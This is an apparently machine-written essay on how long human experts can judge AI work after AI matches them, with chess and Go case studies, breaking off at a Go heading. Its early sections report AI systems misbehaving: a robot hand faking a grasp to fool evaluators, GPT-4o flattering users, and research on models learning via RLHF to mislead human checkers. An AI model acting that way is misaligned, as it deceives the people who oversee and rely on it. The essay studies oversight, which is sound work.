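# How long humans can judge AI output after it reaches expert level: chess, Go, poker, protein structure, competitive programming and mathematics

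## What it means to judge expert-level work, and how the period is dated

AI systems now match or beat the best human experts at a growing list of tasks, including chess, the board game Go, poker, predicting the shapes of proteins, programming contests and parts of mathematics. Experts can still judge a system's work at first after it reaches their level. A chess master who can no longer beat a program may still see that one of its moves was a mistake. Experts in some fields later lost that ability, while in others people still rely on it. How long it lasts matters because developers train and test AI systems largely on people's opinions of what the systems produce.

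### What a wrong rating teaches

Human judgement enters training mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score a system's outputs or pick the better of two, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the system towards outputs the second model scores highly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a case where this worked well. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices between pairs of short video clips, which took the evaluator less than an hour. A robot trained on a formula that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand flipped less gracefully.

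But the results were limited by what the evaluators could see. In another of OpenAI's tasks, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Evaluators approved, so training reinforced the trick. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to make depth visible, which they could do only because they had noticed the problem.

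A much larger case came in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that one of the changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably favoured agreeable answers. Trials with a small group of users looked good. A few of the company's expert testers had noticed a problem that did not show up in the aggregate ratings, and said that the model felt slightly off. The company went with the users' response and launched the update, then began withdrawing it three days later.

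Researchers dispute how readily ordinary RLHF teaches a system to fool its raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check a model's answers before and after RLHF, with three minutes for a question about a long story and ten for a short program. Training barely made the model more accurate, yet the checkers accepted more of its wrong answers, with the share rising from 41% to 65% in one of the reading set-ups. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples had too little text left to settle the question. They fixed this in one set-up, with a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of the model gaming its reward. They did not repeat the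 tests on people. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the usual strength of that incentive is unknown.

Training tends to remove the errors that reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss. For this reason, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that the mistakes of AI research agents will concentrate where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. A reviewer's past success at catching mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to how well she will catch later ones.

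### Four abilities, and a check that needs none of them

"Being able to judge" an AI system covers several abilities that people lose at different times. Suppose an experienced footbridge engineer's firm acquires a program that also designs footbridges. In the first year, the two are equally good. By the third, the program's bridges carry the same crowds with half the steel, and she can no longer produce equal work. But she can still pick out the unsound designs by looking over the program's drawings, and she is nearly always right. This is unaided judgement, the ability to tell good output from bad by inspecting it without a computer's help.

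By the sixth year the program draws dense lattices, and she can no longer judge them reliably by eye. She passes one with a joint that is too weak and rejects one that is fine. A second program then points to the weak joint, and she finds the fault by doing the calculations for that joint alone. Her assisted judgement still works, and will keep working as long as she can check what the second program points to.

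Comprehension means being able to explain why a design is right, not just knowing that it is. People can lose it before or after they lose the other abilities used to judge a design. In the fourth year, the engineer was still correctly approving simpler lattices by her sense of what looks sound, but she could not have told a student why they needed so little steel.

Now the firm builds the bridge, sets water tanks along the deck and measures the sag. This is an external check, a test of output that does not rest on anyone's opinion of it. Other examples are game results, laboratory measurements, test suites for software and proof checkers for mathematics. Such a check can remain usable after all four abilities are lost, because events in the world or a mechanical procedure determine the verdict, and reading it takes far less skill than reaching it oneself. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*,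 a talk from his time as an alignment researcher at OpenAI, Leike (2023) pointed out that anyone can see who won a chess game without understanding the winner's strategy.

An external check covers only what it measures. The water tank test did not measure the effect of thirty winters of rust, and a person still had to decide how much water was enough. Plenty of work has no such check. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI for a living, reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their fields consists of. Software was the exception, since a computer can run a piece of code and register whether it works. Nobody has an equivalent test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. In other cases a test exists but should not be run because it could allow harm. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human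 Feedback* (Leike, 2024) gives the example of judging whether an AI agent's long series of actions harmed someone, where waiting for the result would mean finding out only after any harm was done.

When people can't tell whether a system's answer is correct, they can still check whether it contradicts the system's other answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) did this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* and found that a chess engine gave opposite valuations to equivalent boards. At least one of those valuations must be wrong, even if no human can say which. Passing such a check doesn't show that a system is right, because its answers can be consistent and still wrong.

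People disagree about how much comprehension matters once a check exists. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They want the people responsible for such work to explain it to independent auditors, without AI help, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. This seems too strong for a footbridge that has just held twice its rated load. It is more persuasive for the code and experiments that go into new AI models, which are the authors' concern, because a flaw there can pass into a trained model and may never show up in a test.

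### Too hard to judge, or too much to judge

The engineer could not judge any of the drawings, but even if she had understood them all, she could not have checked four thousand a day. Expert review is slow. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on realistic tasks from many occupations, asked professionals to compare pieces of work without knowing which came from a person and which from a model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so one comparison for each of the 220 tasks in the public set would take more than 220 hours of expert time. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output passes beyond expert understanding.

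The two problems need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers or inspecting a random sample helps when there is too much work to review, but it doesn't help a reviewer who examines flawed work and misses the flaw.

The research field that works on both problems is called scalable oversight, and the term's emphasis has shifted from one towards the other. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), where the term originates, deals mainly with evaluations that take too long to do often. Its example is a robot that cleans offices. The robot's work should be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training run. The robot therefore has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, plus an occasional thorough inspection. The designers know how to get a right answer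 but don't have time to get it often. The paper also mentions actions that happen too fast for humans to judge, which is again a problem of pace and quantity.

Six years later, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used the term "scalable oversight" for supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. A method counts as scalable oversight in their sense only if people can expect it to keep working after models reach broadly human level. More time would not solve this problem, because the supervisor lacks knowledge or skill that the system has. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists cost and complexity as the two sources of the problem. More recent papers often drop the distinction. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites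 the 2016 paper for the question of how to supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's, although that was not the 2016 paper's main concern.

Leike's talk contains the best-known picture of the newer problem. As AI progresses, one line, the difficulty of the tasks that systems take on, rises, while another, the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate, stays flat. Leike expected RLHF to start failing about where the lines cross. Scalable oversight is the attempt to raise the flat line by having AI help people evaluate. The hope that this will work relies on the claim that checking work is easier than doing it.

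In the 2024 talk, he said people could still usually tell whether a chatbot's answer was good. He also said that a standard way of testing evaluators, which is to pay a better expert for the right answer, stops working when no better expert exists. In January 2026, by then at Anthropic, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers could still read and understand what their models produced, so alignment work was still in "easy mode". He also reported little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, after much of a year's effort.

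The picture has no dates, and it shows all human expertise as a single flat line. Fields in which AI has already passed the experts can provide both the missing dates and the differences in human expertise.

### The dating rule

Nobody announces the moment at which a field passes beyond human judgement. Four facts, established separately for each field, come close to fixing it:

- (a) Parity, the date on which an AI system first matched the best human experts under fair conditions.
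- (b) The date after which the best humans no longer compete, because their own work has stopped being a match for the system's.
- (c) The date after which experts' unaided judgement of the output is demonstrably unreliable. Experts count as unreliable once they often accept bad output or reject good output on points that affect the result, even with the time they would normally take.
- (d) Whether an external check remains, and what it fails to cover.

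The judging window runs from (a) to (c). Losing a match is relevant to (a) and (b) but proves nothing about (c), as the example of the coach and the athlete shows. The window has zero length if even the best people in a field could never tell good work from bad by looking at it.

In games, (a) and (b) are matters of record, and players express them on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength by the gap between two ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win is worth 1 and a draw a half. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. At a gap of 800 points, the weaker side can expect about one point from a hundred games. These expected scores hold only among players who share a pool of opponents, so a program's rating from games against other programs is only loosely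 comparable with a grandmaster's.

Outside games, human judges often decide whether a model has reached parity. *GDPval* measures how close models are to professionals by asking other professionals which piece of work is better, and those judges agree with one another 71% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and the judges erred independently and equally often, each would be right about 82% of the time. Judges who share blind spots can agree more than 71% of the time and still be right less than 82% of the time. A parity date set this way therefore depends on the same ability that (c) is supposed to test.

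Date (c) is usually a range. It runs from the last time the record shows experts judging well to the first time someone showed them failing. The two can be years apart because people seldom test experts' judgment. The range also depends on the expert, the time allowed and the kind of output.

The most direct evidence comes from planted errors. In the procedure that Leike recommended, researchers take a real output, add a flaw, show evaluators either the original or the flawed version, and count how often they find the flaw. *EduPanel* (2026) did something similar with an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. Both rates are needed because a judge who rejects everything catches every error. At those rates, if ten of a hundred outputs were flawed, the experts would flag about thirteen, only four of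 them correctly, and miss six flawed ones. However, planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. People tend to plant flaws that other people can find, which makes the judges look better than they are.

Experts' old verdicts are nearly as good as evidence when a later measurement or a stronger program has shown the correct answer. One advantage is that the experts were doing their ordinary work and didn't know anyone would grade it.

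Disagreement among experts is weaker evidence. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), specialists rated research plans by AI agents for a lung cancer task, and two specialists rating the same plan differed by more, on average, than the two kinds of agent being compared. That might mean the plans were beyond them, but it might equally mean that the rating form was poor, that the raters had too little practice with it, or that the plans were all about equally good. The paper leaves these possibilities open. Changes in working habits are also ambiguous. Experts who start consulting a computer before publishing an opinion may have learned to distrust their own judgment, or the computer may simply be quicker.

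## Chess: a decade of close matches, then dependence on engines

Chess has the longest record of the six fields. Players write down every move, so a stronger program can check an expert's judgment of a position decades later.

### From Deep Blue to the last even match

In May 1997 IBM's chess supercomputer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in New York. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 a year earlier. According to Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, no machine had beaten a reigning champion in a six-game match before. But 3½ out of 6 is the score the Elo formula predicts for a player rated only 58 points higher, and two equal players would often produce it by chance. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) warns that the result does not imply that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. The question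 was never settled, because IBM retired the machine without a rematch.

The programs that followed ran on much cheaper computers, and for some years they were about level with the champions.

| Match | Score, machine first | Elo lead that the score implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1997 | 3½–2½ | 58 |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2002 | 4–4 | 0 |
| Deep Junior–Kasparov, early 2003 | 3–3 | 0 |
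| X3D Fritz–Kasparov, late 2003 | 2–2 | 0 |
| Hydra–Adams, 2005 | 5½–½ | 417 |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2006 | 4–2 | 120 |

Matches of four to eight games give only a rough idea of strength, and the terms varied. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title in 2000, had favourable terms against Deep Fritz in 2002. The programmers froze its code well before the match and gave him a copy to practise against for several months. He won two games by playing quietly for long-term advantages that were too far ahead for the program's search to find. A champion could therefore still see things in a position that the program missed, five years after Deep Blue's win.

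That was no longer enough by 2005. Michael Adams, then one of the world's ten best players, managed only one draw in six games against Hydra, a machine with purpose-built chips. The following year Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz without winning a game, and once overlooked a checkmate in one move. No reigning world champion has played a serious match on even terms against a top engine since.

Ratings also point to 2006. AI Impacts notes that Rybka 1.2, the best program on a Swedish rating list, reached 2902 that year, when the highest rating any human had achieved was Kasparov's 2851. The two scales are only loosely comparable. Later contests between grandmasters and engines needed a handicap to be interesting. A contributor to the forum thread *Chess18 event* describes a "quite competitive" rapid match in which the engine Komodo started each game a knight down against the grandmaster Alex Lenderman.

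### What experts made of Deep Blue's moves

The 1997 match also offers some evidence on judgement, because its moves are public and much stronger engines have since analysed them.

Kasparov resigned game 2 after Deep Blue's 45th move, a rook move. In that week's newspaper column *Chess*, Hartston (1997) reported that Kasparov had resigned a drawn position, probably for the first time in his life. He could have moved his queen deep into White's side of the board, given up a bishop and aimed for perpetual check, an endless series of checks that counts as a draw. IBM's team entered the queen move into Deep Blue, which scored it as a draw after several minutes of calculation. A contributor to the forum thread *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2* remembers several people working all night, with every computer they had, to convince everyone else that the position was a draw.

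On this account, the best player in the world mistook a serious error for a winning move, and as a result gave up half a point in a match he lost by one point. People with computers corrected his unaided judgement within a day.

Later engine analysis has given mixed results on whether Black could have drawn. Engines found a better line for White that avoids the perpetual check and leads to a long ending with queens and rooks. When a user in the thread *Did Kasparov resign too early vs Deep Blue?* had two strong engines of about 2014 play the position out, Black drew with thirty minutes a side and lost with an hour. In 2017 MikeGL, in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, posted analysis by the engine Stockfish 8 that holds the draw. Another poster in the same thread reports that Kasparov's book, *Deep Thinking*, calls the position lost after all. In the most recent analysis, *Hi...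 I'm working on engine research*, the hobbyist FireDragon761138 (2025) ran an experimental engine over the whole game. It put White's advantage at 2.69 before the rook move and 0.84 after it, on a scale where 1 is worth about a pawn. By that measure, the move reduced a normally winning advantage to one that often doesn't win.

Deep Blue's last move gave up most of its advantage, and Kasparov probably resigned too early, though nobody can prove this with twenty pieces still on the board. If the position does turn out to be lost, then Kasparov was right and the analysts who spent the night refuting him were wrong, so experts misjudged the position either way. Kramnik similarly resigned the sixth game of his 2002 match in Bahrain in a position that later analysis suggests Deep Fritz could not have won by force.

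The other famous episode occurred in game 1, which Kasparov won. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told UALR Public Radio (2014) that any chess expert in the audience could see that the machine would eventually lose. Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as far as possible, but at the last second a bug made it switch to a completely different one. The statistician Nate Silver, who published Campbell's explanation in 2012, argued that Kasparov took the strange move for a sign of superior intelligence and that it shook his confidence. Boyd, in a University of Houston radio essay, accepts that the move affected Kasparov but thinks its exact effect on his play will never be fully understood.

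This is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The position was already lost, so misreading the move could not change the result. By Campbell's account, the experts in the room had judged the position correctly but could not explain why the machine had moved as it did. Retellings have also inflated the story. Finley, reporting on the bug for *Wired*, linked it to grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's remark about "an incredibly refined move". Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, an article for the chess software company ChessBase, places the remark in game 2, where it fits much better. In that game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns in order to shut down Kasparov's counterplay. Kasparov thought this too human for a machine and suspected that a grandmaster had stepped in. The three top engines of 2015 all choose the same move, so Kasparov was right that it was strong and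 wrong only about its source.

A better test is to grade an expert's written verdicts later. John Nunn, a grandmaster once among the world's top ten, annotated the match soon after it ended, and Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, checked the positions with the modern engine Komodo. In game 4, Nunn criticised four moves by Deep Blue in quick succession. He wrote that one had "no visible purpose", the next undid the machine's earlier good work, another was "very ugly", and the last was inconsistent. Komodo's first choice matched Deep Blue's on the first three, and its analysis supported Nunn's criticism only on the last. Using 1998 software, Nunn also became convinced that Kasparov could have forced a win later in the game, but Komodo found a defence that was also in Deep Blue's log.

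The count of three wrong verdicts out of four should be read with caution, because ChessBase sells Komodo and Albert Silver picked the positions. Komodo also rated the game as nearly level throughout those moves, so the moves Nunn rejected were playable rather than winning. Nunn did better in game 3, where Komodo's analysis matched his view of which plan a puzzling king move had neglected. Prejudice may have contributed to the wrong verdicts. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report on the match, mentions a tendency among commentators, audience and press to praise Kasparov's play and find flaws in the machine's.

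Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that asking grandmasters to grade engines' moves would have worked for decades and then broken down in the late 1990s. He adds that a grandmaster playing against an engine couldn't necessarily tell a slightly better player from a vastly better one. Nunn's notes fit that date. Kramnik's quiet wins in 2002 suggest that the breakdown was gradual and came well earlier in some kinds of position than in others.

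### Endings that experts misjudged for a century

In one corner of chess, experts had run into trouble twenty years before Deep Blue's win. An endgame tablebase is a database of perfect play for every position with a given small set of pieces. Programmers build it backwards from checkmate:

1. The program lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, say king and queen against king and rook, and marks those in which the defender is already checkmated.
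2. It marks every position from which the attacker can move into a marked one. These are wins.
3. It marks every position in which all of the defender's legal moves lead to a win for the attacker. These are losses for the defender.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, keeping count of the moves, until a pass adds nothing new. Once it has done the same for the other side, whatever remains unmarked is a draw.

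For captures and promotions, the program looks up the answer in a smaller table that it built earlier. The program never relies on opinions about good chess, so the result is ground truth.

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built the table for queen against rook in the late 1970s. Textbooks treated this ending as a fairly routine win for the queen. Walter Browne, the United States champion, bet that he could win it against the table within the fifty moves the rules allow, starting from a position that perfect play wins in 31. He failed on his first attempt. The table kept playing defences that looked wrong, such as moving the rook far away from its king, and Browne had no ready answer. After studying, he tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

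Other endgame tables overturned what experts believed about who was winning. Since the middle of the nineteenth century, authorities had held that a lone knight could defend against two bishops by setting up a particular fortress. Generations of strong players had studied these positions with all the time they wanted and agreed. Thompson's 1983 table showed that the bishops nearly always win, although it can take 66 moves.

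Computers then found wins too long for anyone to follow. In 1991 Lewis Stiller, a computer scientist, found a position with rook and bishop against two knights in which the stronger side needs 223 moves to force a decisive capture. Tables for seven pieces, completed in 2012, contain wins of more than 500 moves. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through one of the long wins and found it eerie. He thought a grandmaster understood the moves no better than someone who had learned the game the day before. Nunn studied the five-piece tables for a series of books and found rules that a person could use for many of the shorter wins, along with many mistakes in earlier published analysis. Nobody has found such rules for a win of several hundred moves, in which people can't see any progress for most of the way.

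The first program to play these endings perfectly also showed that experts had never judged them reliably, so there was no useful period in which humans could judge its play. Tablebases cover very little of the game, though, because complete tables stop at seven pieces and a game starts with 32.

### How long people improved the engines

Players who could no longer beat the programs could still contribute when working with them. Kasparov promoted advanced chess, in which both players consult a computer during the game. In June 1998 he drew the first such match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, a month after beating him 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. The engines caught both men's tactical oversights, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage. The match showed that engines helped grandmasters, but no engine played alone, so it could not show whether a grandmaster improved on an engine's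 own play.

An online "freestyle" tournament in 2005 was a better test because it allowed any combination of people and machines. Grandmasters entered with engines. Hydra, which beat Adams decisively at around the same time, entered on its own and failed to reach the knockout rounds. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, both far below master strength, who used several engines on ordinary computers. They couldn't have judged a grandmaster's moves, let alone Hydra's, by looking at them. But they were good at noticing where their engines disagreed, knowing which one to trust in which kind of position, and having the engines analyse those positions further. With this assisted judgement, they finished ahead of both the strongest machine and much stronger players who managed their engines less well.

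It is harder to say when this contribution vanished. A clean test would pit a person using an engine against the same engine alone, on the same hardware, over many games. Freestyle events only approximate this, because entrants brought their own engines and computers, and the best-run teams also tended to have the best equipment. In a large online event in 2014, human–engine teams reportedly still outscored engines playing alone, 53½ to 42. By 2017 an engine playing alone had reportedly won a comparable event. Two tournaments are thin evidence, but they suggest that humans stopped contributing in games played against the clock around the mid-2010s, about a decade after the best players stopped competing unaided against engines.

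One would expect people to keep contributing longest in correspondence chess, because players have days for each move. The international federation's rules allow engines, so players choose the openings and decide what the computers should analyse. In recent world championship finals, roughly 90% or more of the games have ended in draws.

The draw rate might mean that the humans no longer matter, but it fits just as well with a person still improving the engine's choices without affecting the results. Chess is probably a draw with good play on both sides, and anyone with a modern engine and several days can avoid losing. Suppose that a player who improves on the engine wins 6% of his games, loses 4% and draws the rest. His score is 51%, a lead of about 7 Elo points. It would take around a thousand games to distinguish that from luck, and each player in a seventeen-player final plays only sixteen.

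Organisers of contests between engines have the same problem. They get round it by starting games from openings that favour one side, with each engine playing each side once. Game results are a good external check as long as some games aren't drawn.

### Ranking champions with a weaker program

The examples so far have had people judging stronger machines. In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko, computer scientists in Ljubljana, did nearly the reverse when they used the chess program Crafty to rank the world champions from Wilhelm Steinitz in the 1880s to Kramnik. They limited Crafty to a fairly shallow search, and it was probably weaker than several of the players it was grading. They took games from world championship matches, skipped the opening moves, and recorded how much worse Crafty rated each later move than its own first choice. José Raúl Capablanca, champion from 1921 to 1927, had the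 smallest average difference.

Critics objected that a program cannot judge players stronger than itself, because when Crafty and Kasparov disagree about a move, Crafty is more likely to be wrong. In 2008, Guid, Bratko and a colleague responded by repeating the analysis at many search depths, including shallow ones at which Crafty plays quite badly. The players' average losses changed a good deal, but their ranking changed much less, at least for players who were not close together to begin with. Later analyses with stronger engines also ranked Capablanca first.

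A toy version shows why this can work. Suppose every position offers two plausible moves, one better than the other. A player finds the better move with probability p, the judge finds it with probability q, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with a player who is right 90% of the time in 66% of positions, and with a player who is right 80% of the time in 62%. The judge therefore ranks the two players correctly even though both are better than the judge. In general, if the judge is right with probability q, the gap in agreement is (2q − 1) times the gap in accuracy between the players, so any judge who does better than a coin toss will rank them correctly given enough moves. Separating these two players with reasonable confidence takes about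 100 moves from each if the judge is perfect, and about 1,150 if the judge is right 70% of the time.

The critics still have a point about single moves. The judge in the example is wrong about 30% of positions and can't identify which ones, so the method can show who played better over a career but can't reliably show whether a particular sacrifice was sound. It also depends heavily on the mistakes being unrelated. A champion whose taste resembled Crafty's would rank too high, as would one who steered for simple positions, where good moves are easy to find. Guid and Bratko tried to correct for this second problem by measuring how complicated each position was. An AI system trained on its judges' approval is much as if Capablanca had tuned his play to Crafty's preferences, which he never did, so a ranking by those judges loses the protection that independence gave.

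### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero found

Browne's second attempt raises the possibility that experts could recover some of what they have lost if the machine taught them. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this with AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Their preprint, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), distinguishes three sources of superhuman play: sheer computing power, knowledge people lack, and new ways of reasoning with knowledge people already have. Only the last two could be passed on to a person.

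The researchers searched the activity inside AlphaZero's network for "concepts", meaning patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They kept only concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept counted as teachable if a weaker version of the network improved after training on examples of it, and as new if it was better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. For each remaining concept, they chose positions that showed it clearly and turned them into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

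Four grandmasters then worked through the puzzles in three rounds. They solved some without help, studied others alongside AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles built on the same concepts. The blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* lists the participants as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former holders of a world title. All four scored higher in the last round than in the first. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words, so they had to work them out from the moves.

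Schut and colleagues call this a preliminary study and a proof of concept, which seems right. Only four people took part, each with a modest number of puzzles, so a few lucky guesses could affect the results. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain could come from getting used to the kind of position the researchers had selected. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters learned to predict its choices, which is related to understanding them but falls short of it.

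People may also be able to learn less from chess networks than one would hope. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human ideas, such as control of the centre, in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The early layers encoded these ideas with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65%. The AlphaZero study filtered out concepts that another network could not learn from examples, so the grandmasters saw only the part of AlphaZero's knowledge that was easiest to teach.

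### The four dates for chess

- **(a) Parity: May 1997.** One narrow match would be weak evidence alone, but the three drawn matches of 2002 and 2003 confirm that the best programs and the best players were about level in those years.
- **(b) The best humans stop competing: December 2006,** when Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz. Someone who gives more weight to Hydra's win over Adams could say June 2005.
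- **(c) Unaided judgement becomes unreliable: between 1997 and 2006.** The failures start at once, with Kasparov's resignation and Nunn's notes on game 4, while Kramnik was still out-judging a top program in quiet positions in 2002. The judging window was therefore close to zero in sharp positions and at least five years in quiet ones, with nine as a reasonable upper limit. For some simple-looking endings it never opened. Assisted judgement lasted until roughly 2014 to 2017.
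- **(d) External check: yes.** Game results still rank the engines, and tablebases give exact answers for positions with up to seven pieces. Neither explains why a move is good. In positions with more pieces, a result doesn't identify the move that decided the game, and between two nearly perfect players it is usually a draw.

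## Go: from parity to unbeatable in little more than a year

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Players usually have many more moves to choose from than in chess, and they can't tell who is ahead simply by counting pieces. In 2015 the best programs still played like good amateurs. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, then passed every professional within two years. Go champions stayed roughly level with the machines for fourteen months, compared with most of a decade for chess champions.

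### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games, though Fan won two of five faster informal ones. Fan held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks. Lee Sedol of South Korea held the highest and had won 18 international titles. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Around the following New Year, an online account called Master won 60 games in a row against leading professionals at fast time limits. DeepMind then revealed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China, and DeepMind retired it from competition.

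In October 2017, Silver and Hassabis announced in *AlphaGo Zero* that another version had learned Go purely by playing against itself, starting from random moves. After three days of training, it won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network trained for forty days beat Master 89–11. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated all four versions on one Elo scale.

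| Version | Main result | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 online, January 2017; 3–0 against Ke Jie, May 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 89–11 against Master, October 2017 | 5,185 |

The ratings come from games between programs at five seconds a move, so they are only loosely comparable with human ones, but they help explain why so many people misjudged the Seoul match beforehand. Experts had studied the games against Fan, found mistakes in them, and mostly favoured Lee. In *8 years later*, Lee recalls expecting an easy victory. His rating at the time was about 3,540, according to the blog Live in the Future. Against a player of that strength, the program that played Fan would have scored about 9%, and the version used in Seoul about 76%. The experts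 may have judged the Fan games quite well, but the program had improved in the five months since.

### Move 37 and move 78

The most famous move of the Seoul match was AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2, a "shoulder hit", which is a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge. The opponent gets the territory underneath, so the move gives up more territory the further it is from the edge. Go teachers recommended playing it on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth.

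*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes two accounts from inside DeepMind. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo and was in Seoul, recalled that Go players wondered whether the person placing the program's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot watched in the London office, where a colleague who knew the game well was explaining the moves to the staff. The colleague paused, taken aback, and the staff spent the next hour or two trying to work out what the plan might be. One of the two English-language commentators also thought at first that the move was a mistake. Fan Hui was surprised too, but soon called it beautiful.

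One of AlphaGo's networks had learned from human games to predict strong players' moves. It put the chance of a person choosing move 37 at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played the move anyway because its search, guided by what it had learned from games against itself, rated the move highly. The one-in-10,000 figure measured how unusual the move was, not how good it was, and the experts at first confused the two.

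This is not strong evidence that they could no longer judge AlphaGo. They changed their minds within hours, and experts who need that long to appreciate a new idea are still useful judges. But much of the later praise came from people who already knew AlphaGo had won. Silver said the pattern the move created ended up winning the game, but An Younggil, a professional who analysed the match as it happened, thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame.

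The commentators' difficulty in judging who was winning is more telling. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, said that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning had been high from about the middle of game 2, while professional commentators could not tell which side was ahead. Because they didn't know, they also struggled to interpret AlphaGo's seemingly slack moves late in the game, and move 167 looked to them like a blatant mistake.

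AlphaGo's designers built it to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It prefers a 99% chance of winning by 1½ points to an 80% chance of winning by 20. When it is ahead, it will therefore give away points to remove the remaining risks. Professionals who called such moves slack were right that they gave up points, but missed that they made a win more likely. An suggested reading such a move as a declaration of victory. For the same reason, Ke Jie's loss by half a point in the first game at Wuzhen, the smallest possible margin, is weak evidence of how close he came to winning.

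The same rule can produce truly bad moves when the program is behind. If every sensible move loses, the move with the highest estimated chance of winning may be one that works only if the opponent misses an obvious reply. This happened in game 4. Commentators were close to giving up on Lee when he played move 78, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. Gu Li, another leading professional, had not foreseen it and called it divine. AlphaGo's network gave this move, too, about a one in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. The program answered badly while still estimating its chance of winning at 70%, and its estimate did not reflect the trouble until eight moves later. It then played a series of moves that the commentators immediately recognised as poor, and resigned.

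Professionals and stronger programs have since found replies to Lee's move 78 that would have kept AlphaGo ahead. So experts overrated that move at the time, although it did win the game, and underrated AlphaGo's move 37. They were better at judging more familiar kinds of error, and in March 2016 professionals could still spot serious mistakes by a program that was beating them. In game 5, AlphaGo mishandled a corner fight. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, suspected that it had missed a capturing trick that human students learn as a pattern, and Hassabis confirmed that the program had made a bad mistake early on.

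### When the old standards stopped working

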